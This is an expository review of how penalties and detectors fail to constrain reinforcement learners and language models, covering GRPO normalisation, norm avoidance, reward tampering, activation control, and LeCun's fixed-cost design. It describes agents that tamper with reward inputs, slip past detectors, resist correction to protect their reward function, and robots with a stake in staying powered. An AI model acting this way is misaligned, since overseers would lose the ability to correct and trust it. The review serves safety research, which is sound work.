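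Both approaches depend entirely on measured violations. Suppose the limit is 1% but the detector catches only one violation in five. λ stops rising once the measured rate reaches 1%, when the true rate is 5%. If the true rate then falls to 4%, the measured rate is 0.8% and λ goes down. This reduces the penalty for each violation even though violations are four times as common as the designer allowed.

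### When the gain is larger or the penalty is late

Suppose a learner gains 3 points by breaking a rule and loses 10 if a detector registers the violation. The penalty deters the learner only if the expected loss exceeds 3 points, so the probability of detection must be above 0.3. If detection also cancels the gain, the threshold falls to 3/13, or about 0.23.

Training can also lower *p*. For example, the learner might be able to break the rule in a clumsier way that gains only 2.5 but is detected 10% of the time, compared with 50% for the obvious way. The obvious way is worth 3 − 5 = −2 on average, and the clumsy way is worth 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. Trial and error will favour the clumsy way even if the learner has not learned that a detector exists. Tripwires have the same problem if they operate during training. A shutdown that deprives the learner of its remaining reward acts as a penalty of that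 size, so training favours whatever keeps the detector from firing.

Making a penalty larger does not always make it effective. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that when one objective is much easier than another, a model often pursues the easy one whatever weights the designers assign. A penalty can also dominate training. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) describe an "inaction trap", in which a model trained on penalties alone scores best by doing nothing.

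Delay weakens penalties too. Many learning algorithms multiply an outcome that is *t* steps away by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is slightly less than 1. Designers choose γ, and it shrinks later rewards as much as later penalties. The table shows how much a guaranteed penalty of 10 counts at the moment of decision.

| Steps until the penalty | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
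| 50 | 6.05 | 9.51 |
| 120 | 2.99 | 8.87 |
| 500 | 0.07 | 6.06 |

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, an immediate gain of 3 outweighs a penalty of 10 that is certain to arrive 120 steps later. If the chance of detection is only 50%, the gain outweighs the penalty at a delay of just 51 steps.

Setting a limit may not help, because the cost critic in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* shrinks later costs in the same way. The limits that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues studied apply instead to long-run averages, so a late violation counts as much as an early one. Training methods for language models often give a whole answer one score, so delay within the answer makes no difference. But harm that appears after the program has scored the answer doesn't count at all.

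### Penalties that disappear in the arithmetic

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular method for training language models to reason. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the training program compares the answers with one another. Each answer gets an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

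Subtracting the mean removes any reward or penalty that all the answers share. If two of four answers are correct, rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 become advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. If all four answers also break a rule with a penalty of 10, the rewards are −9, −10, −9 and −10, but the advantages are the same as before. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that any constant added to every reward cancels in this way.

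The most frequent violations can therefore be the hardest to correct. If a model breaks a rule in 99% of its answers, all eight answers in a group will break it about 92% of the time (0.99⁸), and the penalty has no effect in those groups.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about size:

| Rewards in the group | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, −10 | 4.33 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
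| 0, 0, 0, −0.1 | 0.043 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |

If a designer sets a penalty of 10 for deleting a customer's files and 0.1 for a spelling mistake, training corrects both equally, at least when the answers' rewards don't otherwise differ. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, so the advantages of the penalised answers become −7.5 and −0.075. It still subtracts the mean, so a penalty that every answer shares cancels out.

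When the answers also differ in quality, the size of the penalty matters, but only up to a point. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a group contains two correct answers, one of which breaks a rule, and two wrong answers that follow the rules.

| Penalty | Advantage of the correct answer that follows the rules | Advantage of each wrong answer | Advantage of the answer that breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
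| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.49 | −1.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

Raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 barely changes how strongly training discourages the violation. Its main effect is to remove the difference between right and wrong answers. This is a problem for methods that enforce a limit by raising λ. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, point out that when a program combines rewards and costs before dividing, changing one λ also changes the relative weight of the reward and of every other constraint. They avoid this by standardising each component separately before combining them.

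Length can also dilute the penalty for a wrong answer, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains. Some versions of GRPO average the training signal over an answer's tokens, the words and word fragments that the model produces one at a time. A disadvantage of 1 then becomes 0.01 per token in an answer of 100 tokens and 0.001 per token in an answer of 1,000.

Normalisation resembles gating more than the other effects do, because it changes the strength of the signal after the detector produces it and before the machine learns from it. But the designers build it into the formula from the first training step, and it can strengthen a small penalty as easily as it weakens a large one.

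### Harm that incurs no penalty

A penalty cannot discourage harm that the designers did not measure. Li and Shi give the example of an agent that phones a bank to settle a billing dispute. If the training program checks only whether the agent settled the dispute, the agent receives no penalty for skipping a security check or calling someone who had asked not to be contacted. Such shortcuts often make success more likely, so training can encourage them.

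Sometimes the designers do measure the behaviour, but the learner can trigger an exception to the rule. Alcaraz (2026) calls this "norm avoidance" in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. In one example, an automated tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. It waits at a stop to collect more passengers, becomes late, and then speeds. The detector works and the program applies the rule as written, yet the tram is never penalised. The policy that earned the most reward behaved as intended in only one of six small test cases.

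Alcaraz proposes tracking who caused the exception. An agent counts as responsible if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than some other available action would have. A tram could then speed without blame if an obstacle had delayed it, but not if it had fallen behind by driving slower than it needed to.

### Tampering with the penalty

In norm avoidance, the penalty's rule and its input stay intact, but a learner could also change either one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, the rule that turns information into reward, from tampering with the information that the rule receives. A self-driving car could tamper with the function by editing its scoring program, or with the information by exploiting a fault in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have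 arrived.

Everitt and colleagues analyse these incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One path might run from an agent's action to the position of a diamond and then to the reward, and another from the action to the reward function and then to the reward. An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path from its actions to its reward, however capable the agent is. The diagrams can therefore rule out an incentive, but they cannot prove that one exists, because the effect along a path could be zero.

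Their main example is a small grid where the agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The reward function is wrong at first, giving +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. The user corrects this mistake if the agent passes them. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch these values between +1 and −1. An ordinary reward-maximising agent will set both values to +1 and push all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area, so no object carries a penalty any more.

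One remedy is to make the agent judge its plans by its present reward function. The agent then gains nothing by changing that function, because it scores the resulting future by the old one. But if it takes into account that a new reward function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to protect the present one and may resist correction. In the grid, such an agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. A designer who wanted to add a penalty later could meet the same resistance.

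Everitt and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if the agent plans as if its present reward function will guide all its later actions, even though the function may change. The agent then has no reason to seek or avoid a change. In the grid, it does not avoid the user. It accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. This result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores the state of the world rather than the function's own settings.

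The agent could instead treat the user's wishes as a fixed fact to discover. Feedback is then evidence about the reward, and falsifying it would not change what the user wants. This approach depends on the designer correctly describing how feedback relates to the user's wishes. If the description is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. It may also seek more information in ways nobody wants, such as interrogating the user.

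False inputs need a separate solution. In another version of the grid, the agent can attach pictures of diamonds to its own camera, and the reward function counts the diamonds the camera shows. Everitt and colleagues consider basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead. An agent that has covered its lens with pictures can still predict that there are no diamonds behind them. This can work only if the agent has no incentive to distort its beliefs, the reward function interprets them correctly, and the agent sometimes observes enough to know whether it has completed the task.

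If an agent navigates with the same camera that its reward function uses, tampering with the camera impairs its navigation. If the reward function has its own sensor, the agent could falsify that sensor without blinding itself. Separating the detector from the learner can therefore strengthen the incentive to tamper, even if it makes tampering harder.

All of this applies to agents that choose actions to maximise reward. A language model whose weights were adjusted using a reward does not necessarily plan to obtain it. The diagrams show only which actions would increase reward, so researchers still have to test whether a particular model acts on that incentive.

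### Forgetting a penalty that rarely comes

When a penalty works, the learner breaks the rule less often and so receives fewer of the penalties that taught it to comply. A neural network uses many of the same weights for different tasks, so new learning can overwrite what the network learned earlier. Suppose other learning raises the rate of violations by 0.01 percentage points per attempt, and each penalised violation lowers it by one percentage point. These effects balance when one attempt in a hundred is a violation, so the learner keeps breaking the rule at about that rate and relearning it from the penalties.

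*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes agents that periodically return to catastrophic states after forgetting them. A change of task can have a similar effect. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), a learner's violations of its safety rule rose when it switched from operating a tap to pressing a button, although the rule had not changed.

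A model with frozen weights cannot forget in this way. The risk returns when developers train it further on something else, especially if they leave out the old penalty.

### Which of these require planning?

Planning matters most for tampering, but tampering doesn't always require it. Everitt and colleagues mention the rats that James Olds and Peter Milner fitted with electrodes in 1954. The rats could press a button to stimulate their brains' reward areas, and they did so persistently enough to neglect food and sleep. They did not need to understand the wiring, because the researchers had put the button within reach. Similarly, an agent can learn to tamper with its reward process by ordinary trial and error if it can stumble on a way to do so during training. It has to plan when the route is long or hidden, or when it has only one chance.

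| How the penalty loses its hold | What this requires | Closest case in animals |
|---|---|---|
| A gain outweighs it | Ordinary optimisation | A mouse that risks a shock for a reward |
| It comes too late | A discount factor below 1, or scoring that ends too soon | Sunburn, which hurts hours after the exposure |
| Normalisation removes or shrinks it | Only the designers' formula | None, since the learner plays no part |
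| Nobody measures the harm | Ordinary optimisation | A child who cannot feel a broken bone |
| The learner creates an exception | Trial and error over several steps, or planning | None among the experiments on punishment |
| The learner changes the rule or its input | Access, plus luck or planning | A rat with an electrode in its brain |
| Further training overwrites the lesson | Continued learning without enough reminders | Growing careless after years without a burn |

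Showing that a model cannot plan an attack on its own reward process therefore addresses only part of one row of the table. The failures in most of the other rows can occur even in a model that has no information about the penalty.

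## What have experiments with artificial learners shown?

Tampering is the easiest of these failures to reproduce in an experiment, because a researcher can give an agent a button that switches off its own aversive signals. Metoyer (2026) gave agents such a button in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, and almost none of them learned their task. Other experiments have tested whether penalties can restrain a learner and whether language models can change their own internal activity.

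### A button that relieves every need

An agent earns a homeostatic reward by bringing an internal need back to its preferred level, much as eating relieves hunger. Once the need is met, the agent has nothing more to gain, so it has less reason to take extreme actions. Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö designed small grid worlds that test agents on such bounded goals. An agent can fail by piling up something it already has enough of, or by serving one need and neglecting another. Metoyer asked whether a bounded reward is also safe from tampering.

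The agents moved around a grid and could see only a small area of it. In the first task they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. They had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (satisfied) to 1 and grew a little at every step. A new view lowered the first need by 0.1, while picking up an object or opening a door relieved the matching need completely. The needs combined into a single drive:

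drive = (need for views)² + (need to pick up)² + (need to open)²

The reward at each step equaled the fall in the drive, and any rise brought a penalty equal to the rise. Reaching the goal added a reward of up to 1, with smaller rewards for slower solutions.

In some runs the agents also had an action that set all three needs to zero. Using it tampers with the information the reward function receives but leaves the function itself intact. Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for two million steps per run, and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of the run.

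| Task | Growth of needs per step | Advantages normalised? | Solved with the button | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door | 1/160 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Key and door | 1/160 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Key and door | 1/40 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Key and door | 1/40 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Second task | 1/160 | Yes | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In the first task, the agents succeeded in 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it. The result was even clearer in the second task, which required them to unlock a door and pick up a ball.

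### Why pressing the button was not the best strategy

The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and no agent can collect more relief than that. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D_T the drive at the end, the rewards over an episode add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

because every term in the middle cancels. The drive can never fall below zero, so the total is at most 0.75. The first press can collect all of it. After that the needs grow again, which costs the agent a little, and the next press only wins back what it has just lost. Discounting does not help the agent, since each repayment comes later than the loss and so counts for slightly less.

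An agent that never reaches the goal can therefore earn no more than 0.75, however often it presses the button. To see what a successful agent could earn, Metoyer found the shortest solution to each of 200 layouts of each task. In the first task, an agent that took this route and pressed the button once or twice on the way would earn at least 1.46. The trained agents earned about 0.7. Solving the task would have earned them more, so they failed because they did not learn to solve it, not because they had found a more rewarding alternative.

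This failure differs from the one in Everitt's diamond grid, where an ordinary reward-maximising agent has good reason to tamper. An analysis of incentives would have predicted that Metoyer's agents would press once or twice and then get on with the task. But Metoyer calculated this only after the experiments, and the calculation assumes that the agent can see the whole grid.

The agents' actions were close to random, unlike those of the rats that pressed a lever for brain stimulation and neglected their food. The agents picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. When needs grew slowly, they pressed the button on 6 to 10% of steps, less often than an agent choosing at random among its seven actions would.

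Metoyer's untested explanation is that the blind agent would press about 91 times in 640 steps, which should keep its needs near zero and collect most of the available relief without any learning. An agent would then have little more to learn from the signal about keys and doors. The logs are consistent with this. Nearly every agent reached the goal by chance, typically within the first 27,000 or so steps, but only 7 of the 77 that reached it and later failed had begun to learn from it. The training algorithm also gives a small bonus for random behaviour, and Metoyer tried only one size of bonus, so the result may depend partly on that size.

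Agents did worse with need signals they could relieve by pressing a button than with no need signals. With advantages normalised, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal solved 11 of 20 runs. Adding the need signals raised this to 20, and adding the button as well lowered it to 1.

### A small charge restored the task

Metoyer then charged the agents for each press.

| Charge per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing | Typical episode length |
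|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 22 steps |

The jump between charges of 0.01 and 0.1 per press makes sense if we add up the charges over an episode. At 0.01, agents pressed about 27 times per episode, for a total charge of 0.27, well below the 0.75 that relief could bring. At 0.1, the same presses would have added up to 2.7. The agents still learned more slowly with a charge of 0.1 than with no button.

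Before the experiment, Metoyer predicted that with a charge of 0.1, 17 of 20 agents would keep pressing and only 3 would solve the task. Instead, 7 still pressed at least once per episode, and all 20 solved the task.

The results did not support 9 of the 23 hypotheses that Metoyer wrote down in advance. Several concerned "farming", in which an agent without the button repeatedly drops the key and picks it up again to relieve the same need. In the first task, farming became common when needs grew quickly, reaching 18 of 20 runs at one setting, even though it left the other two needs unmet and the agents' total reward was negative. A formula meant to predict how many agents would farm was inaccurate. Metoyer also suspected that agents started farming before they had found the goal, but starting them in the same room as the goal made no difference (10 of 20 farmed, against 9 of 20). In the second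 task, Metoyer expected up to 12 of 20 agents to farm, but none were farming by the end of training.

The reset result appeared in both tasks, which makes it more convincing than the findings on farming. But both tasks used small grids and one learning algorithm, and the button was always within reach. The experiment cannot show how often an agent would find its own way to tamper if nobody gave it one.

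### Penalties that worked

Li and Shi tested penalties on a small language model that carried out computing tasks by typing commands. A fixed rule checked each command and penalised destructive ones, such as deleting a database. Over five training runs, the model averaged 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 when training rewarded only the outcome. It also issued about 13 productive commands per episode instead of 4, so the drop in violations did not come from doing less.

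The model rarely completed a task with the penalty (10%) or without it (12%), and the difference could easily be chance. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a model that often succeeds and often benefits from a destructive shortcut. Li also works for a company that builds agents of this kind and has an interest in the method working.

The penalty avoided several of the problems from the last section. It applied to the offending command rather than the whole answer. The training program scaled penalties and task rewards separately, so neither swamped the other. The program also gave credit for the correct alternative, and a few demonstrations ensured that the model tried that alternative early in training. Because some attempts broke a rule and others did not, the model could still learn from the penalty when every attempt failed the task and received the same outcome reward.

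In one experiment, a larger model learning to prove theorems received only a penalty for each invalid step, with no reward for the outcome. Its success fell to almost zero in all three runs, an example of the inaction trap. Adding credit for progress fixed this in one run out of three.

Penalties can also backfire when the rule has little to do with the task. On a test of airline customer service, Li and Shi used general rules, such as confirming before taking an action, and the model learned to avoid risky actions altogether. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not cause this, but training with them worked no better than training on the outcome alone.

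Li and Shi also compared a fixed detector with a learned one. In one version a simple rule decided when to penalise the model, and in the other a copy of the model judged the model's behaviour. The copy caught every violation but also raised some false alarms. Violations fell to 0.38 per episode with the rule but stayed at about 0.94 with the copy, and the model trained with the copy never completed its task. This favours the fixed rule, though less decisively than Li and Shi suggest. Task success with the rule averaged 0.33 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give.

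### Too many penalties at once

In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a very small language model to write social media posts. They rewarded posts that resembled successful ones and added separate penalties for copying the prompt, repeating phrases, giving similar answers and leaving the answer empty. Typical rewards were between 0.1 and 0.8, while the penalties together could reach 0.85. The model increasingly copied familiar text, including its own instructions. They cut the penalties by 60 to 75% to restore the balance between rewards and penalties.

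An earlier run had shown how such a collapse can become permanent. After about 100 steps, all eight answers to each prompt were identical, consisting of the article's title and a link. The model probably adopted this bland answer because it avoided penalties, then stayed with it because identical answers produce no training signal to push the model away. Krishnan and Evans write that the model had learned to treat identical answers as safe because they produce no training signal, but a missing signal cannot attract a model to an answer.

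These observations were made while building a system, not in a controlled comparison, and the paper elsewhere gives the largest combined penalty as 2.8. Still, the pattern resembles the behavior of the rats that feared the shock without learning which lever caused it and pressed both levers less. A learner that cannot tell which action brings a penalty may do less of everything.

### Intrinsic fear

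Lipton and colleagues tried in 2016 to make a penalty arrive before the harm. Their agents were the ones that kept returning to catastrophic states after forgetting them. The researchers added a second network, called a fear model, which learned to estimate the probability that a catastrophe would follow within a few steps. It learned from a separate store of situations that had come shortly before earlier catastrophes, so those examples remained available after the agent had stopped having accidents. The agent then learned from

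reward + discounted value of the next state − λ × predicted probability of catastrophe

where λ sets the strength of the fear. Agents with intrinsic fear solved simple problems on which ordinary agents kept failing, and they did better on several Atari games.

In this design, the learned part of the system strengthens a fixed signal by adding a penalty when it predicts danger. If the fear model fails to predict a new danger, the agent gets no early warning and has to learn from the catastrophe. The cost critics in later constrained methods predict total cost, not the chance of a catastrophe in the next few steps.

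### Can a language model regulate its own activations?

None of these learners could turn down a signal inside itself, as the brain does when it weakens pain at the spinal cord. The nearest parallel comes from research on language models. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and the numbers each layer passes on are called activations. Researchers can find a pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept, such as bread. They then use a weighted sum to score how strongly the pattern is present, as the Neurologic Pain Signature does for brain scans.

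In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models to copy a neutral sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word. They adapted the task from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The model writes the same sentence either way, so its choice of words cannot explain a difference in the score.

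Most models raised the word's score by more than five standard deviations of the normal variation between sentences when told to think about it. They could usually also follow an instruction to think about it at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4. When told not to think about it, they mostly just brought the score back to its level when the word wasn't mentioned. The largest drop below that level was about 1.5 standard deviations, and for most models it was less than 0.6.

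This asymmetry matters for the comparison with pain because a person who reduces pain weakens the effect of a burn that is still there, while a model that does not think about bread mostly adds nothing, and its activations end up in their ordinary state. The words in the experiment were also harmless and concrete, so the results may not carry over to more complicated concepts.

Nobody had trained these models to control their activations. Kowalski and colleagues followed two models through training and found that their overall control scores rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training to about 0.4 at the end. Larger and newer models were not consistently better at controlling their activations, and no model could confine the change in activations to a chosen layer.

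### Learning from feedback

Other researchers gave models a score for their own internal activity instead of naming a concept, much as people in a brain scanner can watch a display of their own brain activity. The first such study, *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), showed each model sentences labelled according to its own activations, then asked it to produce activations matching a given label. The models could do this, and the paper concluded that they can control some of their internal activity.

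Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, pointed out a simpler explanation. If the sentences with one label all describe kind acts, a model can write another sentence about kindness, as any reader of the examples could, and its activations will match without any deliberate control. The researchers therefore made four models repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns and showed them a score after each turn. They tested every sentence with a score that rewarded positive sentiment, one that rewarded negative sentiment, and a random one. In the main results on sentiment, the measured positivity drifted upwards whichever score the models received. Some differences between the conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent across models and types of sentence.

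*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok et al., 2026) tested both explanations. In the first experiment, a model wrote sentences to raise or lower a score computed from its own activations or another model's. The best-performing model moved its own score by 24 points, on a scale where 100 points covers nearly the whole range of ordinary sentences. But it moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so it had probably learned which sentences worked and had no special access to its own activations.

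The second experiment fixed the sentence, so the model could not choose its words. Seven of ten models showed no control over the score. In the other three, the score after 30 turns differed by 1.8, 1.1 and 0.4 points between sessions with instructions to raise it and sessions with instructions to lower it. To rule out ordinary drift, Baldelli and colleagues compared these sessions with others in which the scores were random. The effect seems real, but it is about a tenth of what a model can achieve by choosing its words. The researchers have not established how a number in the conversation changes the way the model processes the sentence.

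The models in this study were fairly small, with 9 to 32 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better. When the team replaced the other scores with scores from detectors for concepts such as deception, no model learned to lower the detector scores as instructed. This result applies only to models without special training, since training a model against a detector can make the detector less informative.

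In one of the brain-feedback studies, people learned to change activity in regions that respond to pain, yet their pain ratings stayed the same. The language model studies don't show whether something similar happens in models, because they measured changes in activations without testing whether those changes made a model respond less to a warning or a penalty.

### Recovering from imposed activations

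McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to an unwanted signal in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They added a fixed pattern to a model's activations at every word it wrote, which pushed it towards an irrelevant topic. In one example, they asked a model to explain probability while the added pattern represented human body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability, although the pattern was still active.

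Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B started again and improved in 3.8% of nearly 4,900 responses, and four smaller models did so in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 responses produced without the added pattern contained a restart. The researchers counted only restarts that the model announced, so they would have missed any unannounced return to the topic.

The model could notice the problem just by reading what it had already written, without sensing its own activations. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the same off-topic text to a copy without the added pattern, the copy restarted more often (7 to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2 to 3%) and nearly always succeeded.

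The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. With the pattern active and no earlier text, the model's writing scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance. When it continued from a relevant passage supplied by the researchers, it scored 30.4, and its own text after a restart scored 54.5. Relevant text evidently helps the model stay on topic, but accounts for only about half the improvement. The wording of the correction may be especially helpful, or some internal process may counteract the pattern. Switching off 26 internal features linked to self-correction reduced the number of restarts by a quarter, which shows that these features contribute to restarts but not what they do.

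Telling the largest model to get back on track whenever it noticed itself drifting raised its successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. Training a smaller model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often but did not raise the share of restarts that improved the answer. Most of this looks like interference at the action stage, because the researchers kept adding the pattern at the same strength and the model sometimes wrote about probability anyway, much as the cook carries the hot pan to the counter.

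## Would unchangeable pain-like drives keep an AI in check?

Metoyer's agents could switch off their needs because the experiment gave them an action that did so. A designer who wanted a pain-like signal to keep constraining a machine might instead put it where neither training nor the machine could change it. In 2022, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published a design for future AI that included such a signal.

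### Discomfort that training cannot change

LeCun's machine would choose its actions using a world model, learned from observation, that predicts the results of a possible series of actions. A cost module scores the predicted outcomes by the machine's discomfort, and the machine searches for the series with the lowest total. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes two parts of the cost module. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and computes immediate discomfort, for example from damage to the machine or a broken built-in rule. The critic is trainable and predicts what the intrinsic cost will be later. For the burned cook, the intrinsic cost corresponds to the pain of the burn, and the critic to her hesitation when she next sees a handle over the flame.

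*LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) collects LeCun's descriptions of the intrinsic cost module. A robot would feel something like pain from excessive force or dangerous heat, and something like hunger when its battery ran low. It would also find the pain of nearby humans unpleasant and their company rewarding. LeCun wrote that the module "must be immutable and not subject to learning", because otherwise the machine's behaviour could collapse or drift in a bad direction.

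LeCun's machine would calculate its discomfort every time it made a plan, unlike a language model that receives penalties only in training. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasts systems that are safe by design with language models, which developers try to make safe by fine-tuning.

LeCun has kept to this view. In August 2025 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving machines nurturing instincts, and LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own idea. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that LeCun wanted guardrails to make AI subservient to humans and empathetic, plus many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He compared these guardrails and rules to animal instincts.

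In *World Models*, the slides for an April lecture, LeCun (2026) still presents the 2022 design as the long-term goal. He places guardrail costs along the predicted sequence, so a plan can incur a cost for harm on the way to a good result. He also recommends using reinforcement learning only when a plan's outcome differs from the machine's prediction, and then only to adjust the world model or the critic. Learning would therefore not change the guardrails. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told the audience that acting without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous.

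### Machines with something at stake

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argued in 2019 that a machine should have a body to look after. Living things have to keep their temperature, energy and chemistry within limits or die, and their feelings reflect how well they are doing. Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials with many sensors, so that the robots would be vulnerable and could register harm to themselves. They argued that a robot with something at stake would have its own reason to act intelligently and might cope better in unfamiliar surroundings. They also wanted such robots to have empathy, so that the robots would feel bad when others were harmed.

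Unlike a penalty that exists only as a number, damage to a vulnerable body still affects a robot that can't sense it. If the robot disables the sensor that detects tears in its skin, the skin stays torn and the robot soon works less well, much as the children who could not feel pain kept getting fractures. But this gives the robot a reason to protect only itself, and any protection for other people depends on the empathy, which the designers would also have to build.

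### How a thought reaches an inborn circuit

Byrnes's account of the brain shows how a learned prediction could affect a fixed alarm. What he calls the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its output is more or less random at first and becomes useful through experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits. It supplies the drives and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other teaching signals. This is Byrnes's own hypothesis, and he does not claim that neuroscientists agree on it.

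LeCun compared the intrinsic cost, which is unchangeable, to the amygdala. That is an odd comparison under Byrnes's division of the brain, because the amygdala learns. The hypothalamus and brainstem would be closer matches.

Inborn circuits cannot easily use learned ideas. The neurons that come to represent a bird in a mouse's visual cortex depend on what the mouse has seen, so its genes cannot connect those neurons to an escape circuit in advance. Byrnes argues that this is why the steering subsystem has its own, simpler senses. A circuit in the mouse's brainstem detects an expanding dark shape overhead and makes the animal run. Yet a person's heart can also race when they open an unpaid tax bill, which no such detector could recognise.

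In Byrnes's explanation, the brain contains hundreds or thousands of small predictors. Each learns to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem a fraction of a second before it arrives, based on whatever is active in the cortex. When someone thinks about eating sweets, for example, one predictor signals that a sweet taste is likely. Together, the predictions form a scorecard in a fixed format, so the inborn circuits can use it whatever the thought is about. This also lets people influence some involuntary responses. Someone who has learned that thinking of kittens shivering in the rain makes them cry can imagine the kittens to bring on tears.

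The inborn circuit can then do one of two things with a prediction:

- If it defers, it adopts the prediction as its own output.
- If it overrides, it ignores the prediction and produces a different value, based on its own senses or on other predictions.

Byrnes illustrates overriding with an experiment in which rats learned that a cue meant disgustingly salty water. When the rats were later short of salt, they approached the cue eagerly, though they had not yet tasted the water while short of salt. Byrnes suggests that the rats' general prediction was still that the water would be bad. In this account, a second predictor predicted that salt was coming, and an inborn circuit that detected the shortage overrode the general prediction.

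Suppose the cook believes the stove is off. When she sees the pan, her learned predictors signal no danger. Her inborn circuits have no other evidence, so they follow that prediction and she reaches out calmly. When she touches the metal, her nociceptors fire and the circuits override the prediction, so her belief prevents alarm only until the burn. Learned thought can therefore quiet an inborn response whenever the inborn circuit relies on learned predictions.

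Deferring also affects learning. A predictor learns from the signal that arrives just after its prediction, but while the circuit defers to it, that signal is its own next prediction. If it steadily predicts a danger of 2 when the real danger is 8, the alarm stays at 2, and nothing corrects the predictor until the circuit overrides it.

Some findings on hunger and breathing fit this account. The activity of a hungry mouse's AgRP neurons starts to fall before its first bite, as it would if an inborn circuit provisionally responded to a prediction of food. The brainstem senses carbon dioxide directly, so a person holding her breath cannot prevent the urge to breathe just by expecting to be fine.

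The findings on pain fit less well. If a circuit either defers to a prediction or overrides it, pain ratings should follow either the expectation or the heat, but in Yazdanpanah's experiment they reflected both. Many circuits switching at different times could produce this mix, and the ratings may not reflect the inborn signal at all. The brain can also weaken a pain signal at the spinal cord, so a circuit that overrides a prediction may still receive a weakened signal.

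### Drives that give a machine reasons to resist

Byrnes argues that the pain and hunger in LeCun's design could make a machine harder to control. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to stay switched on, gain resources and prevent people from changing that goal, because these help it achieve the goal. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. A robot that dislikes a low battery, and realises that people might refuse to recharge it, has a reason to charm them or to find a socket it can use without permission. If people can cause it pain, it also has a reason to take that ability away from them.

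LeCun has argued that intelligence alone does not bring a desire for self-preservation or dominance, according to a comment on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* (2023). That may be true of intelligence in general, but hunger and pain terms would give this particular machine a reason to preserve itself. A drive that stops when the battery is full, like the needs of Metoyer's agents, limits what the robot gains by charging now, but the robot still has a reason to secure electricity for tomorrow.

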